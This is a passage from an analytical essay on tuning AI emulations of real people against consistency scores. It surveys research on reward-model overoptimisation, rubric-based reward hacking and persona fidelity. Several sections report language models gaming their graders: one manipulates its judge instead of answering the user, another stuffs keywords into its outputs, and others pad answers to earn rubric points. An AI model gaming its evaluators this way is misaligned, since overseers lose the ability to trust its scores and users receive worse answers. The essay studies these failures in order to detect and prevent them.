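The pilot is misleading because the squared term is tiny when x is small. At x = 0.2 it lowers D by 0.012, or about one case in 83, which is too small an effect to detect with a decision set of ordinary size. Manheim and Garrabrant describe this kind of extremal Goodhart, in which a simple relationship fits the observed range but omits terms that become important beyond it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) argues that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation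 increases. In the example, the change is gradual but still misleads the builder.

Even a weak optimiser can cause this damage. A builder who increases x by 0.1 at a time and keeps each change that raises S reaches x = 1 after ten rounds. Every round raises S, but the last seven also lower D.

### Overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of such reversals in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, which score a reply by how much people would like it. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used one large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, to predict its preferences. Then they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

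They used two methods. In best-of-n, the language model writes n replies and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's distribution of replies has moved from where it began. The gold score followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

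α determines how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β how strongly the later losses pull it down. For best-of-n the peak is at d = α/(2β). The invented trade-off has the same form, since D gains x(0.20 − 0.30x) over its starting value. Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to extremal Goodhart. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so optimisation could go further before the gold score fell. The best-of-n curve also held up as a prediction. They chose it using data up to n = 1,000, and it then fitted results up to n = 60,000.

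The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and used best-of-n with n up to 8,192. The highest gold score each proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. By that formula, increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

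In their theory, the useful amount of KL divergence also grows with the logarithm of M. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, which grows with the logarithm of n. So twice as many comparisons justify at most about twice as many candidates, and doubling the candidates adds little KL divergence. A score trained on one researcher's few hundred recorded preferences can therefore support only modest tuning, and collecting a few hundred more won't help much.

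### Optimising against a model judge

Recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model that grades replies, which is closer to how builders tune emulations. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned judges of up to 14 billion parameters to reproduce the ratings of a larger gold judge, then used each one to train language models. When the judges rated replies without reasoning first, most of the trained models eventually got the top score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. Before it was used for training, the 14-billion-parameter judge had an agreement of 0.88 with the gold judge, where 1 is perfect, so high agreement on ordinary replies did not show that the judge was safe to train on.

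Liu and colleagues read the replies of the best-scoring model trained with a judge that reasoned before rating, and found that it had learned to manipulate the judge instead of answering the user. Rising gold scores had made such judges seem to solve the problem. The manipulation also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Gao and colleagues had considered their own models too weak for adversarial Goodhart, but this model managed it with 8 billion parameters. A stronger judge is therefore a poor substitute for D, since the same text may fool both judges but can't change recorded decisions.

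Other experiments give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for each question, and add up the points. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained a model on medical rubrics with a weaker judge and checked it regularly with a stronger one. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%. Hiding a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them, reduced the later decline but didn't stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and by 16.4 points with about half the criteria hidden.

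A score can mislead because the judge misapplies the rubric or because the rubric leaves something out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) separates these problems. It reports how many of the criteria that the training judge counted as newly satisfied were unanimously rejected by a panel of three frontier models. On medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training with a weak judge and stayed between 15% and 21% with a strong one. Yet strong judges comparing whole answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model even to the one trained with the strong judge. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, relevant and concise.

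For an emulation, the profile of the original person serves as the rubric, and a better judge can't make up for what the profile leaves out.

Tuning on a sum of points can worsen decisions even if every criterion is sensible. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on medical rubrics raised its rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. But the model's score on separate physician-written criteria, which test whether the answer gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

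The way the rubric awards points explains much of this. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. A persona rubric with nine criteria for voice and one for the verdict would have the same defect, because an emulation could get the verdict wrong and still earn 90% of the points.

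The researchers then sorted the criteria into a few groups and gave points for a group only if the answer met all of its criteria. This raised the score on the physicians' criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Shortening the answers barely helped. A language model, not doctors, scored the answers against the physicians' criteria.

### How much pressure each method applies

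Optimisation pressure is how strongly a tuning method pushes an emulation toward high scores. The easiest method to analyse is best-of-n, which samples n of the emulation's ordinary replies and keeps the one that scores highest. This can make any particular reply at most n times as likely. If the emulation would write a bizarre but high-scoring memo once in 10,000 attempts, best-of-100 will produce it at most once in 100.

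Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Each update starts from the model that the last one produced, so a trick that was very rare at first can end up in every reply. Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also found that penalizing KL divergence worked much like stopping early, and gave no better gold score at the same KL divergence. Liu and colleagues found that such a penalty didn't prevent the gold score from falling. The judge-trained characters described earlier, whose consistency scores came close to the maximum, were under this kind of optimization pressure.

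People who tune by hand usually compare few prompts. Someone who tries 50 will probably read some of the output and notice a catchphrase in every memo. But one edit to a prompt can change every reply, and the changes accumulate over months of small improvements. The invented emulation reached x = 1 in ten rounds, which needed only 11 settings.

Automatic prompt optimisers remove the reader from this process. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), the judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords when it rated an agent's explanations. The optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the score without adding meaning. The judge had also been overfitted to the 15 cases that its developers used to adjust it. It matched human labels on 80% of those cases, but on 51.9% of the full set of 54.

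Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, but also reached a higher peak gold score. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares changes to weights, selection among outputs and changes to prompts, and shows that distance from the starting model can't rank them by risk in general. The risk also depends on which replies exploit the score's errors. Best-of-n will quickly find an error that a typical reply already exploits, but it may never reach one that only very unusual replies exploit. Reinforcement learning might reach it.

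### When the score and agreement rise together

S and D are most likely to rise together when something basic is wrong with the emulation. For example, restoring persona text that the software has dropped, or adding the original person's writings to a prompt that had none, should improve both the voice and the decisions. Early gains of this kind are good evidence that the repair worked, but poor evidence that another fifty rounds of tuning would also improve the decisions.

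They can also keep rising if the builder doesn't have to choose between them. With unlimited space in the prompt, the builder in the invented example could add style excerpts without removing decision records. The excerpts might still distract the model, but the main reason D fell would be gone.

With a more accurate score, tuning can continue longer before the decisions start to get worse. In the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge peaked on a separate medical benchmark at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. However, that benchmark also used a rubric, so it could have the same omissions that the judges without a rubric had detected.

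The effect of tuning on a score also depends on what the emulation is for. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that one way of adding up points lowered the quality of medical decisions by 28.9 points on one set of prompts, but raised the corresponding measure for writing by 16.0. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the writing models may have worked the extra material into the text instead of appending it. An emulation that drafts routine letters may be closer to the writing case, while one that reviews grants is closer to the medical case, because good phrasing doesn't make up for a wrong verdict.

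## Experiments comparing better imitation with better fidelity

A direct test of the danger in tuning would tune the anchoring of a real person's emulation on a consistency score and compare its decisions with the person's before and after tuning. The two closest experiments each do part of this. One trained models on researchers' papers and compared their proposals with what the researchers did next. The other trained models on a judge's score, then asked people which model's reply was closest to their own. In both, some scores rose while other evidence of faithfulness stayed flat or got worse. However, one kind of training in the second experiment seemed to bring the replies closer to the person.

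### Predicting a researcher's next approach

The study of 217 AI researchers uses only each researcher's first-author papers, since first authors usually contribute most of the ideas. For 100 researchers, ten senior PhD students sorted the papers by topic and copied out the parts of each introduction that gave the background, motivation, approach and solution. A language model did this for the other 117 researchers, whom the main experiments left out.

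Gu and colleagues tested models on each researcher's most recent topic, typically about two years newer than the earlier material. In the standard set-up, a model received a description of the new problem and two of the researcher's earlier papers, then wrote an approach and a solution. The new topic could be very different from the earlier work. For example, one researcher's earlier paper tested whether models can draw inferences from sentences containing "and", "or" and "but", while the new problem was whether a strong model can teach a weaker one by explaining its answers.

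Two automatic scores compared the proposal with the researcher's published text. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words they share, and BERTScore compares their words using embeddings. GPT-5-nano, a small model, also rated each proposal from 1 to 5 on its similarity to the real one and on how well it matched the researcher in five ways:

- premise, or how the researcher frames problems;
- strategy, such as preferring methods that people can interpret;
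- logic, or how the researcher gets from a problem to an idea;
- vocabulary;
- avoidance of approaches that the researcher has criticised.

In one experiment, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned one model on all the researchers' earlier papers together, with a written profile to identify whose work each paper was. The table compares the jointly trained models with the same models before training, when they had no information about the researcher.

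| Score | Llama-3.1, untrained | Llama-3.1, joint training | Qwen-3, untrained | Qwen-3, joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 22.12 | 28.04 | 23.08 | 27.16 |
| BERTScore | 81.39 | 83.35 | 81.21 | 83.48 |
| Similarity to the real proposal | 3.22 | 3.03 | 3.41 | 2.99 |
| Premise | 3.03 | 2.81 | 3.51 | 2.71 |
| Strategy | 3.15 | 3.00 | 3.66 | 2.89 |
| Logic | 3.00 | 2.72 | 3.44 | 2.59 |
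| Vocabulary | 3.05 | 2.86 | 3.36 | 2.82 |
| Avoiding criticised approaches | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.62 | 3.34 |

Training made both models' wording closer to the published text, but the judge rated their ideas as less like the researcher's. Qwen-3's scores fell much more, by 0.80 for premise and 0.85 for logic. The one exception was that Llama-3.1 became better at avoiding approaches the researcher had criticised. This might be because a proposal that mentions fewer methods has fewer chances to include a disliked one, but Qwen-3 got worse on the same score.

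The models more likely learned how introductions to AI papers sound in general than how each researcher writes. Learning each researcher's voice should have raised their vocabulary scores, but both scores fell. The results are therefore not a clear case of mimicry improving while judgment gets worse. Gu and colleagues similarly suggest that training on many people at once averages away what is distinctive about each.

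Length may also have affected the ratings. The approach and solution in a real introduction together average about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), so training on them probably made the proposals shorter, and the judge may prefer fuller answers. GPT-5.1 had by far the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the main models, about 9.5, and the judge's highest ratings.

Someone emulating one researcher is more likely to train a model on that researcher's papers alone. When Gu and colleagues did this, the scores barely changed. Llama-3.1's ROUGE-1 score rose from 22.12 to 22.49 and its premise score from 3.03 to 3.05. Qwen-3's ROUGE-1 score rose from 23.08 to 23.40, and its premise score fell from 3.51 to 3.50. Each model had little training data, because researchers averaged about 19 papers and some of those were reserved for testing. The sharp fall under joint training therefore doesn't predict what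 would happen to a single emulation.

#### A prompt that resembled the scoring guide

Prompting raised the judge's scores much more than individual training did. The most elaborate method had the model draft an answer, look up techniques from the researcher's earlier papers, and rewrite the draft to fit a profile of the researcher. With this method, Qwen-3's premise score rose from 3.51 to 4.01 and its logic score from 3.44 to 3.97, while its ROUGE-1 score fell from 23.08 to 20.86.

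The gain might reflect closer agreement with the researcher, but the profile had the same five headings as the judge's scoring guide. The prompt also told the model to replace generic terms with the researcher's keywords and to remove anything the researcher avoids. Some of the gain may therefore have come from tailoring the proposals to the scoring criteria. Comparing each proposal's main choice with the researcher's real choice would help settle this. The score closest to such a comparison, similarity to the real proposal, rose only from 3.41 to 3.64.

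### The other-author control

Gu and colleagues ran their own version of the wrong-character test in *HEART-Bench* by giving models the papers of randomly chosen other authors. They also tried giving no papers, giving other papers by the same researcher on the new topic, and revealing the researcher's actual motivation and core idea. These are GPT-5.1's scores:

| Material given to GPT-5.1 | Premise | Similarity to the real proposal |
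|---|---|---|
| None | 4.16 | 3.64 |
| Another author's papers | 4.08 | 3.49 |
| The researcher's papers on earlier topics | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| The researcher's other papers on the new topic | 4.51 | 3.72 |
| The researcher's actual core idea | 4.64 | 3.99 |

The researcher's own earlier papers produced better scores than another author's. Gu and colleagues take gaps like this as evidence that models can imitate a particular person's behaviour. But scores were also worse with another author's papers than with no papers at all, so part of the gap comes from the harm done by unhelpful material. A randomly chosen author is also likely to work on topics further from the researcher's. A fairer control would use a peer who works on the same problems as the researcher.

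Providing the researcher's earlier papers, rather than none, raised the premise score by 0.10 and lowered similarity to the real proposal by 0.02. The run that included the core idea can serve as a rough ceiling for calculating person-specific gain. By that measure, the earlier papers produced about a fifth of the possible gain on premises (0.10 / 0.48 = 0.21).

The same pattern appears across the 19 models in the study's appendix. The similarity score is the study's closest measure of whether a model proposed what the researcher proposed. Giving the models the researcher's earlier papers lowered this score for 18 of them and left it unchanged for GPT-3.5. Many of the differences are small, and the tables give no margins of error.

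The control also shows how a stronger model can be mistaken for a more faithful emulation. With the researcher's earlier papers, GPT-3.5 scored 3.39 on premises and GPT-5.1 scored 4.26. Without any papers, they scored 3.28 and 4.16. The papers added about the same amount for each model, 0.11 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-5.1, so nearly all the improvement between the two models was unrelated to the researcher.

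The judge's standards help explain why its scores separated people so poorly. Under the scoring guide, a proposal gets a 3 if it "could have been written by any researcher in the field". GPT-5.1 averaged 4.16 on premises without being told anything about the author. It may have recognised some of the published papers from its training data. But the judge also saw the real solution and a profile built partly from the paper being tested. A sensible answer to that paper's problem would fit the profile no matter who wrote it.

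People gave a very different picture. Three senior PhD students read 100 proposals from each of four set-ups and sorted them into four categories:

| Set-up | Unrelated to the author's thinking | Simple imitation of earlier work | Failed attempt to transfer the thinking | Successful transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-235B, earlier topics | 11% | 58% | 31% | 0% |
| Qwen-3-235B, new topic | 3% | 35% | 60% | 1% |
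| GPT-5.1, earlier topics | 9% | 51% | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, new topic | 3% | 26% | 67% | 4% |

With papers on earlier topics, the usual failure was to reuse a technique or experimental set-up from them.

The low success rates are only rough estimates of fidelity. The raters agreed only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.43), and they were students, not the researchers being emulated. Gu and colleagues don't report how raters scored the researchers' real proposals, so we don't know how often a real one would have counted as a successful transfer. But the contrast with the judge still matters, because a builder who saw only GPT-5.1's premise score of 4.26 out of 5 would not have known that readers found successful transfer in just 2% of cases.

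#### Introductions and decisions

The study also treats published introductions as records of how researchers think, although they are polished accounts that colleagues and reviewers may have shaped. A model would score badly if it proposed an equally good approach that the researcher could have chosen at another time.

*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (2026) trains models to predict researchers' next decision from the project up to that point. Training on these intermediate decisions improved predictions beyond what the final papers offered. So a builder with access to a researcher's notes, emails or abandoned drafts should probably use them as well as the publications.

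That study also scores what the researchers did separately from how they described it. Its judge records whether a predicted decision changes the same component of the project as the real one and carries out the same scientific operation. The study also tested the judge on faithful paraphrases of real decisions, plausible decisions about a different component, and unrelated decisions. The judge's scores matched the intended ones in each case. But the decisions belong to projects, and several people may have made them together, so the results don't show how well a model can predict one person.

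### Rewarding stances instead of wording

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared imitation training with a method meant to capture what a person thinks. It used 216,000 public responses from about 26,000 people, including news comments, book reviews, emails and replies to strangers' personal dilemmas. For most of the data, a model summarised up to 20 of each person's earliest responses in a profile. The models being compared then had to write that person's responses to later posts.

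Ordinary fine-tuning trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce the real responses word by word. A Claude Haiku 4.5 judge picked out one to three key points from each real response, scored how well the model's response covered them, and subtracted points for irrelevant or conflicting additions. The model averaged 6.5 out of 100 after this training, compared with 9.5 before it. Wu and colleagues read the fine-tuned model's replies and found that it copied people's tone well but often took the opposite opinion.

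The paper does not report how many opinions were reversed, and the imitation-trained replies also tended to be too long, which the judge penalised. Separate scores for stance, meaning the position a response takes, are clearer evidence. HumanLM is the model trained with the paper's new method.

| Type of response | Untrained | Imitation training | HumanLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 10.3 | 7.3 | 14.1 |
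| Book reviews | 34.1 | 25.6 | 39.5 |
| Personal dilemmas | 38.8 | 22.7 | 49.9 |
| Political blogs | 20.4 | 11.3 | 22.7 |
| Chats with an assistant | 4.1 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Business emails | 27.5 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

Imitation training made stances less accurate in four of the six types and slightly more accurate in the other two. The largest losses were on personal dilemmas and political blogs, where people mostly write to say whom or what they support. An emulated grant reviewer's task is closer to these than to chatting with an assistant, although a reviewer has professional standards that an angry commenter may lack.

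#### How HumanLM works

HumanLM's training rewards the model for inferring six things behind a person's response: beliefs, goals, values, stance, emotions and communication style, such as whether the person asks questions or makes assertions. At each step, the model is given one of these to describe for a particular person and post. For stance, it might write "disagrees with the policy". A judge compares several such descriptions with the person's real response and scores each from 0 to 1. These scores are the rewards for reinforcement learning.

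The model is also rewarded for whole replies. Before writing one, it infers the person's likely stance, emotions and other states. Wu and colleagues argue that a reward for the reply alone gives poor guidance, because a reply with the right stance and the wrong emotion can score the same as one with the wrong stance and the right emotion, so the score doesn't show which part to fix. Training on whole replies alone gave an average score of 10.4, while HumanLM reached 13.2.

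These inferred states are guesses from what someone wrote, and a polite email may hide its author's real opinion. HumanLM also scored only 13.2 out of 100, so it missed most of what people said, even on a measure that gives partial credit.

#### Asking the people themselves

Wu and colleagues then tested three of the models with 111 online workers. Each worker answered some questions for a profile and wrote a reply to a post about a personal dilemma. They saw one reply from each model, in random order, and rated how similar each was to their own. The table shows the share of workers who rated each model's reply highest, alongside the automatic scores for personal dilemmas in the main benchmark.

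| Model | Embedding similarity (× 100) | Judge's score | Workers who rated it closest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with reasoning | 44.5 | 20.4 | 30.6% |
| Rewarded for whole replies only | 46.3 | 23.8 | 27.9% |
| HumanLM | 46.2 | 25.6 | 41.4% |

Rewarding whole replies raised both automatic scores, but only 31 workers rated the resulting model closest, compared with 34 for the untrained one. That difference is too small to be evidence that the training did harm, but the result shows that both scores can improve without the people being emulated noticing.

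HumanLM did better with the workers, who reported that its replies more often matched their stance and main reasons. Embedding similarity would not have identified HumanLM as the better model, because the model rewarded for whole replies scored 0.1 points higher on that measure for these posts. The judge did rank HumanLM first. The judge's scores also have some further support, because a Gemini 3 Pro judge ranked the models consistently with them on political blogs.

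Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing what happens when an emulation is tuned on a score. A judge supplied the training reward, and the people being emulated then assessed the result. But they rated overall similarity, which includes tone, and they had not made a separate decision that the researchers could compare with the model's. The workers' test also left out the imitation-trained model, so it doesn't show whether people would have noticed that model's reversed opinions. Abdulhai and colleagues did train characters on a consistency score, but those characters weren't based on real people who could judge the likeness.

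However, textual similarity and fidelity can improve together. Across all six types of response, HumanLM's average embedding similarity was 45.7, compared with 42.5 for the untrained model with reasoning, a relative gain of 7.5% on a score that wasn't used as a reward in training. Better stances evidently brought the text closer to what people wrote. Training for embedding similarity wouldn't necessarily improve the stances, though, because two texts can become more alike in other ways. Wu and colleagues' embedding results don't include the imitation-trained model, which would have been the most useful comparison.

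### Choosing a reply and writing one

An emulated reviewer may be better at choosing between "approve" and "reject" than at writing a review in the original person's words. In *TwinVoice*, Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested choosing and writing on the same material. In one task, models saw a person's past messages and picked that person's real reply from four options. In the other, they wrote a reply, and a GPT-5 judge decided whether it was more like the person than three wrong options were. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time in either task.

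On average, the best model chose correctly 76.2% of the time, while the best result for writing was 48.5%. The judge sometimes makes mistakes, which may explain part of this gap. On 50 examples, its choices agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

The wrong options also affected how hard choosing was:

| Source | Wrong options | Best result, choosing | Best result, writing |
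|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese microblogs | Real replies by other users | 53.9% | 38.7% |
| Telegram messages | Mostly or wholly written by GPT-5 | 84.4% | 54.0% |
| Novels | Written to suit other characters | 90.2% | 53.4% |

A model could pick out some of the Telegram replies by noticing which option a human wrote, without knowing anything about that human. The microblog result is better evidence that models can recognise an individual, and it is much lower. On 50 microblog examples, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time and three human annotators averaged 64%. The annotators were strangers who had read the same history, so someone who knows the person could score higher.

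The results for written replies are more worrying for the use of text-similarity scores. The seven models' average BERTScores all fell between 75.8 and 76.9. GPT-3.5 scored 76.2 and GPT-5 scored 76.7, although the judge accepted 37.4% of GPT-3.5's replies and 48.5% of GPT-5's. A real improvement raised the score by only 0.5 points, a difference that ordinary variation between test sets could easily hide.

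Du and colleagues did not tune any of the models, so their results can't show what happens when someone optimises a score. Their paper is also unclear about how stable the models' opinions were. It lists consistent opinions among the models' relative strengths in the results, but unstable opinions among the failures in the conclusion.

#### Matching reasons and matching text

Survey emulations provide more direct evidence that writing like a person is different from choosing like them. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* compared the reasons that emulations and real participants gave for their reactions to product claims, mailers and commercials. Emulations with more faithful reasons also predicted participants' ratings and rankings more accurately. But faithful reasons did not significantly predict how similar the emulations' open-ended answers were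 to the participants' (coefficient 0.006, p = 0.21).

Style and reasons were only loosely connected too. The researchers rated how analytical or intuitive each answer sounded, and the emulations sounded more analytical than the people. The size of this difference correlated only weakly (−0.15 to −0.25) with how faithful the reasons were. An emulation could therefore match a person's style without matching their reasons, or the reverse. These correlations come from existing emulations, so they don't prove that improving the reasons would improve the choices, but they give a builder more cause to examine reasons than to measure textual similarity.

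The Individual Turing Test similarly found that fine-tuning did better on chat style and retrieval did better on opinions. A sensible starting point for emulating a researcher is therefore to retrieve their past decisions and the reasons for them, and to add fine-tuning only if it doesn't lower agreement with the researcher's decisions.

#### The right mix in the wrong places

Training can also give an emulation a realistic range of responses without teaching it when to use each one. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (Kumar, Vold and colleagues, 2026) examined replies to 1,280 situations that people had described on Reddit. It sorted the advice into five styles, based on how comforting or challenging it was and whether it helped the person see the situation realistically. Human advisers varied their style with the situation. Training models to imitate human replies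 widened their range of styles, but the models matched styles to situations imperfectly.

This concerns human advisers in general, but a single emulation could have the same fault. The fund reviewer might be encouraging about half the time and severe the rest. An emulation that copied those proportions would look more like her than one that was always encouraging, but its decisions could be no better if it were severe about the wrong proposals. A builder can catch this by comparing the emulation's verdict with hers on each proposal, since the totals will match even when the individual verdicts don't.

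### Accurate personas that are nearly the same

Scores can also look good because most people agree about most things. *The Persona Fidelity Gap*, from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, compares language-model personas, some built from a real person's review history, with about 268,000 people who reviewed products on Amazon. The researchers placed people and personas in the same space, with those who had similar tastes close together.

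The personas ranked items correctly 72–85% of the time. But their coverage, roughly the share of real people whose preferences were close to those of at least one persona, was only 4.6–9.4%. Personas within a group were also nearly identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94–0.99, compared with 0.56–0.68 for matching groups of real people.

Personas can produce good rankings despite poor coverage, because a persona with average tastes will rank popular products well for almost anyone. Using a real person's history reduced one measure of the distance between personas and people about 30-fold compared with writing personas freely, but it did not restore the missing variety. These results come from two open-weight models, and stronger models may do better.

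*Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) similarly concludes that, in surveys, richer personas do not make emulations faithful to individuals. A builder working on one person may need a second emulation for comparison to notice that the first is too generic, like the survey emulations described earlier. If emulations of the fund reviewer and of a colleague give the same verdicts on proposals where the two women disagreed, at least one of the emulations is reproducing general good sense.

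A model can make personas differ by exaggerating them, so variety alone isn't enough. *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026) measures fidelity by whether personas assigned a high level of a trait score higher on it than those assigned a low level. The easiest way to do well is to push the two groups to opposite ends of the scale. Qwen3-32B scored about 0.94 on fidelity, with an enormous average gap of 13.7 standard deviations between the groups.

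Fine-tuning that model for role-play reduced the gap to 9.6 standard deviations, but it also reduced coverage of human answers from 0.64 to 0.56. In another model, persona training cut the gap from 7.8 to 4.1 and fidelity from 0.92 to 0.80. The personas became less exaggerated because they became more alike. Both results concern populations of personas with assigned traits, but they are a reason not to assume that a less extreme emulation is a more individual one.

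### Newer and larger models

Recent frontier models follow personas so well that a builder may no longer learn much from persona scores. *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real ones. On one benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 99.3 out of 100 for agreement with the real users' personas. The paper's own nine-billion-parameter model, trained on human conversations and realistic user behaviour, scored 99.4.

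The simulated users differed in their behavior. The specially trained model scored 91.3 on how users shared information during a conversation, and Claude Opus 5 scored 69.5. On pacing, they scored 91.2 and 72.5. Real users leave preferences unstated, change their minds and ignore questions, but models trained to be helpful assistants tend to give clear and complete answers.

Phan and colleagues had the same GPT-5.5 agent try to complete customer-service tasks with different users. It succeeded 63.6% of the time with real people and 82.4–84.4% of the time when frontier models played the users. With small models that had no special training, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with real people. Simulators trained to play users came within 10.3 points of the result with real people.

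These simulators represent users in general, so the study doesn't measure fidelity to one named person, but its method would still apply to an emulated reviewer. If applicants revise their proposals after each round of comments, the builder could compare how many eventually pass with the emulation and how many pass with the reviewer herself. An emulation that was too forthcoming about its objections might pass far more proposals, even if every comment sounded like hers.

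*MIMESIS* also reports that the released HumanLM model scored 49.6 on a broad test of simulation skills, including conversation, social behaviour and role-play, while the untrained Qwen3-8B scored 49.7. HumanLM's advantage in matching people's public comments did not carry over to simulating people in general, so a builder should test such a model on the kind of decision the emulation will make.

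## Steadiness over a long session and agreement with the person

Builders usually judge an anchor by how little the emulation changes during a session. This test is fair only if the emulation made the same decisions as the person at the start, and if nothing in the session would have changed the person's mind.

### Bias and noise

Suppose the fund reviewer would reject a proposal. A builder submits it to two emulations of her, ten times each, each time in a new session. Emulation A approves it all ten times, while Emulation B rejects it seven times and approves it three times.

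| | Emulation A | Emulation B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs that agree with each other | 45 of 45 | 24 of 45 |
| Runs that agree with the reviewer | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

A makes the same wrong choice each time, which is bias, while B's choices vary on the same case, which is noise. A builder who only compares runs with each other will detect the noise but not the bias, and so will prefer A.

The same thing can happen with numerical grades, where the average squared error equals the square of the bias plus the variance. If the reviewer would give a proposal 4 out of 10, an emulation that always gives 7 has an average squared error of 9. One whose grades average 4 with a standard deviation of 2 has an average squared error of 4, though it looks much less reliable.

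Noise is also easier to reduce. If the builder takes the majority verdict of five runs, B is right about 84% of the time, while A is still always wrong. But taking the majority can turn noise into bias. On a proposal where each run of B has only a 30% chance of being right, the majority of five is right about 16% of the time, so the majority verdicts vary less than single runs but are wrong more often.

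An anchor can have the same effect. Suppose the anchor is a reminder before every answer that the reviewer favours cheap experiments. Runs that could have gone either way on a cheap proposal will tend to approve it. That helps if she would approve it too, but not if the proposal has the one flaw she never accepts.

### A simulated surgical department

In *Consistent but Biased*, Bai, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured how personas affect both kinds of error in medical decisions. In October 2026 they had seven agents play a spine surgery department and discuss 20 published cases of spinal cord compression in the neck. They generated the reports on each patient once and reused them word for word, so the evidence never changed. They varied only the prompts of the chair, who made the final decision, and the deputy. The chair either had no persona or followed rules for a consultative, autocratic or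 avoidant style, and each version decided every case three times.

| Chair | Chose to operate now | Cases where all three runs agreed | Agreement expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 93% | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 2% | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

The autocratic and avoidant chairs were far steadier, but chance accounts for most of the difference. The avoidant chair ordered more tests in 95% of runs. If each run made that choice at random with 95% probability, three runs would all agree about 86% of the time (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), whatever the patient's condition. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, did not rise, although it is unstable when one choice dominates.

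Bai and colleagues use "bias" to mean a shift from the chair with no persona. They don't treat the published treatments as correct answers, because each was one team's choice. The study therefore can't show which chair was closest to a real surgeon. But the two steadiest chairs disagreed in nearly every case about whether to operate now, so they can't both resemble the same surgeon.

In one case, a 75-year-old man was losing his ability to walk and had both spinal cord compression and signs of excess fluid in the brain. With no persona, the chair reached three different decisions in three runs. The consultative chair ordered more tests every time, and the autocratic chair chose neck surgery every time without mentioning the fluid. The real team also operated on the neck first, but the patient kept getting worse and later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. The autocratic chair matched the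 real team's first decision, but its consistency wasn't evidence that it would, because the consultative chair was equally consistent and chose differently.

A builder can also miss such a shift by defining decisions too broadly. The chairs planned for surgery at some point in 88–100% of runs, so the personas mainly changed its timing. An evaluation that recorded only whether surgery was planned would have missed most of the effect. For an emulated reviewer, "fund it now" and "fund it after a pilot" should likewise count as different choices.

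Bai and colleagues also tried prompts that described only the chair's personality, without rules of conduct. The autocratic and avoidant versions kept 57% and 76% of their effect on the choice to operate now. They reproduced how quickly such a chair decides and how many tests it orders, but not its habits of ignoring warning signs, dropping backup plans or leaving the decision to the family. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may suppress these habits. If so, a personality profile may fail to reproduce a researcher's bad habits, such as dismissing objections without reading them, even when those habits affect decisions.

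### Measures that compare an emulation with itself

Many drift measures use the emulation's own earlier answers as the reference. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, do this for models that hold conversations as invented people. Before a conversation starts, they ask the model what values guide its decisions, how it copes with stress or uncertainty, and what motivates it. They ask again at intervals, in a separate copy of the conversation, and calculate

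drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(A₀), E(Aₜ))

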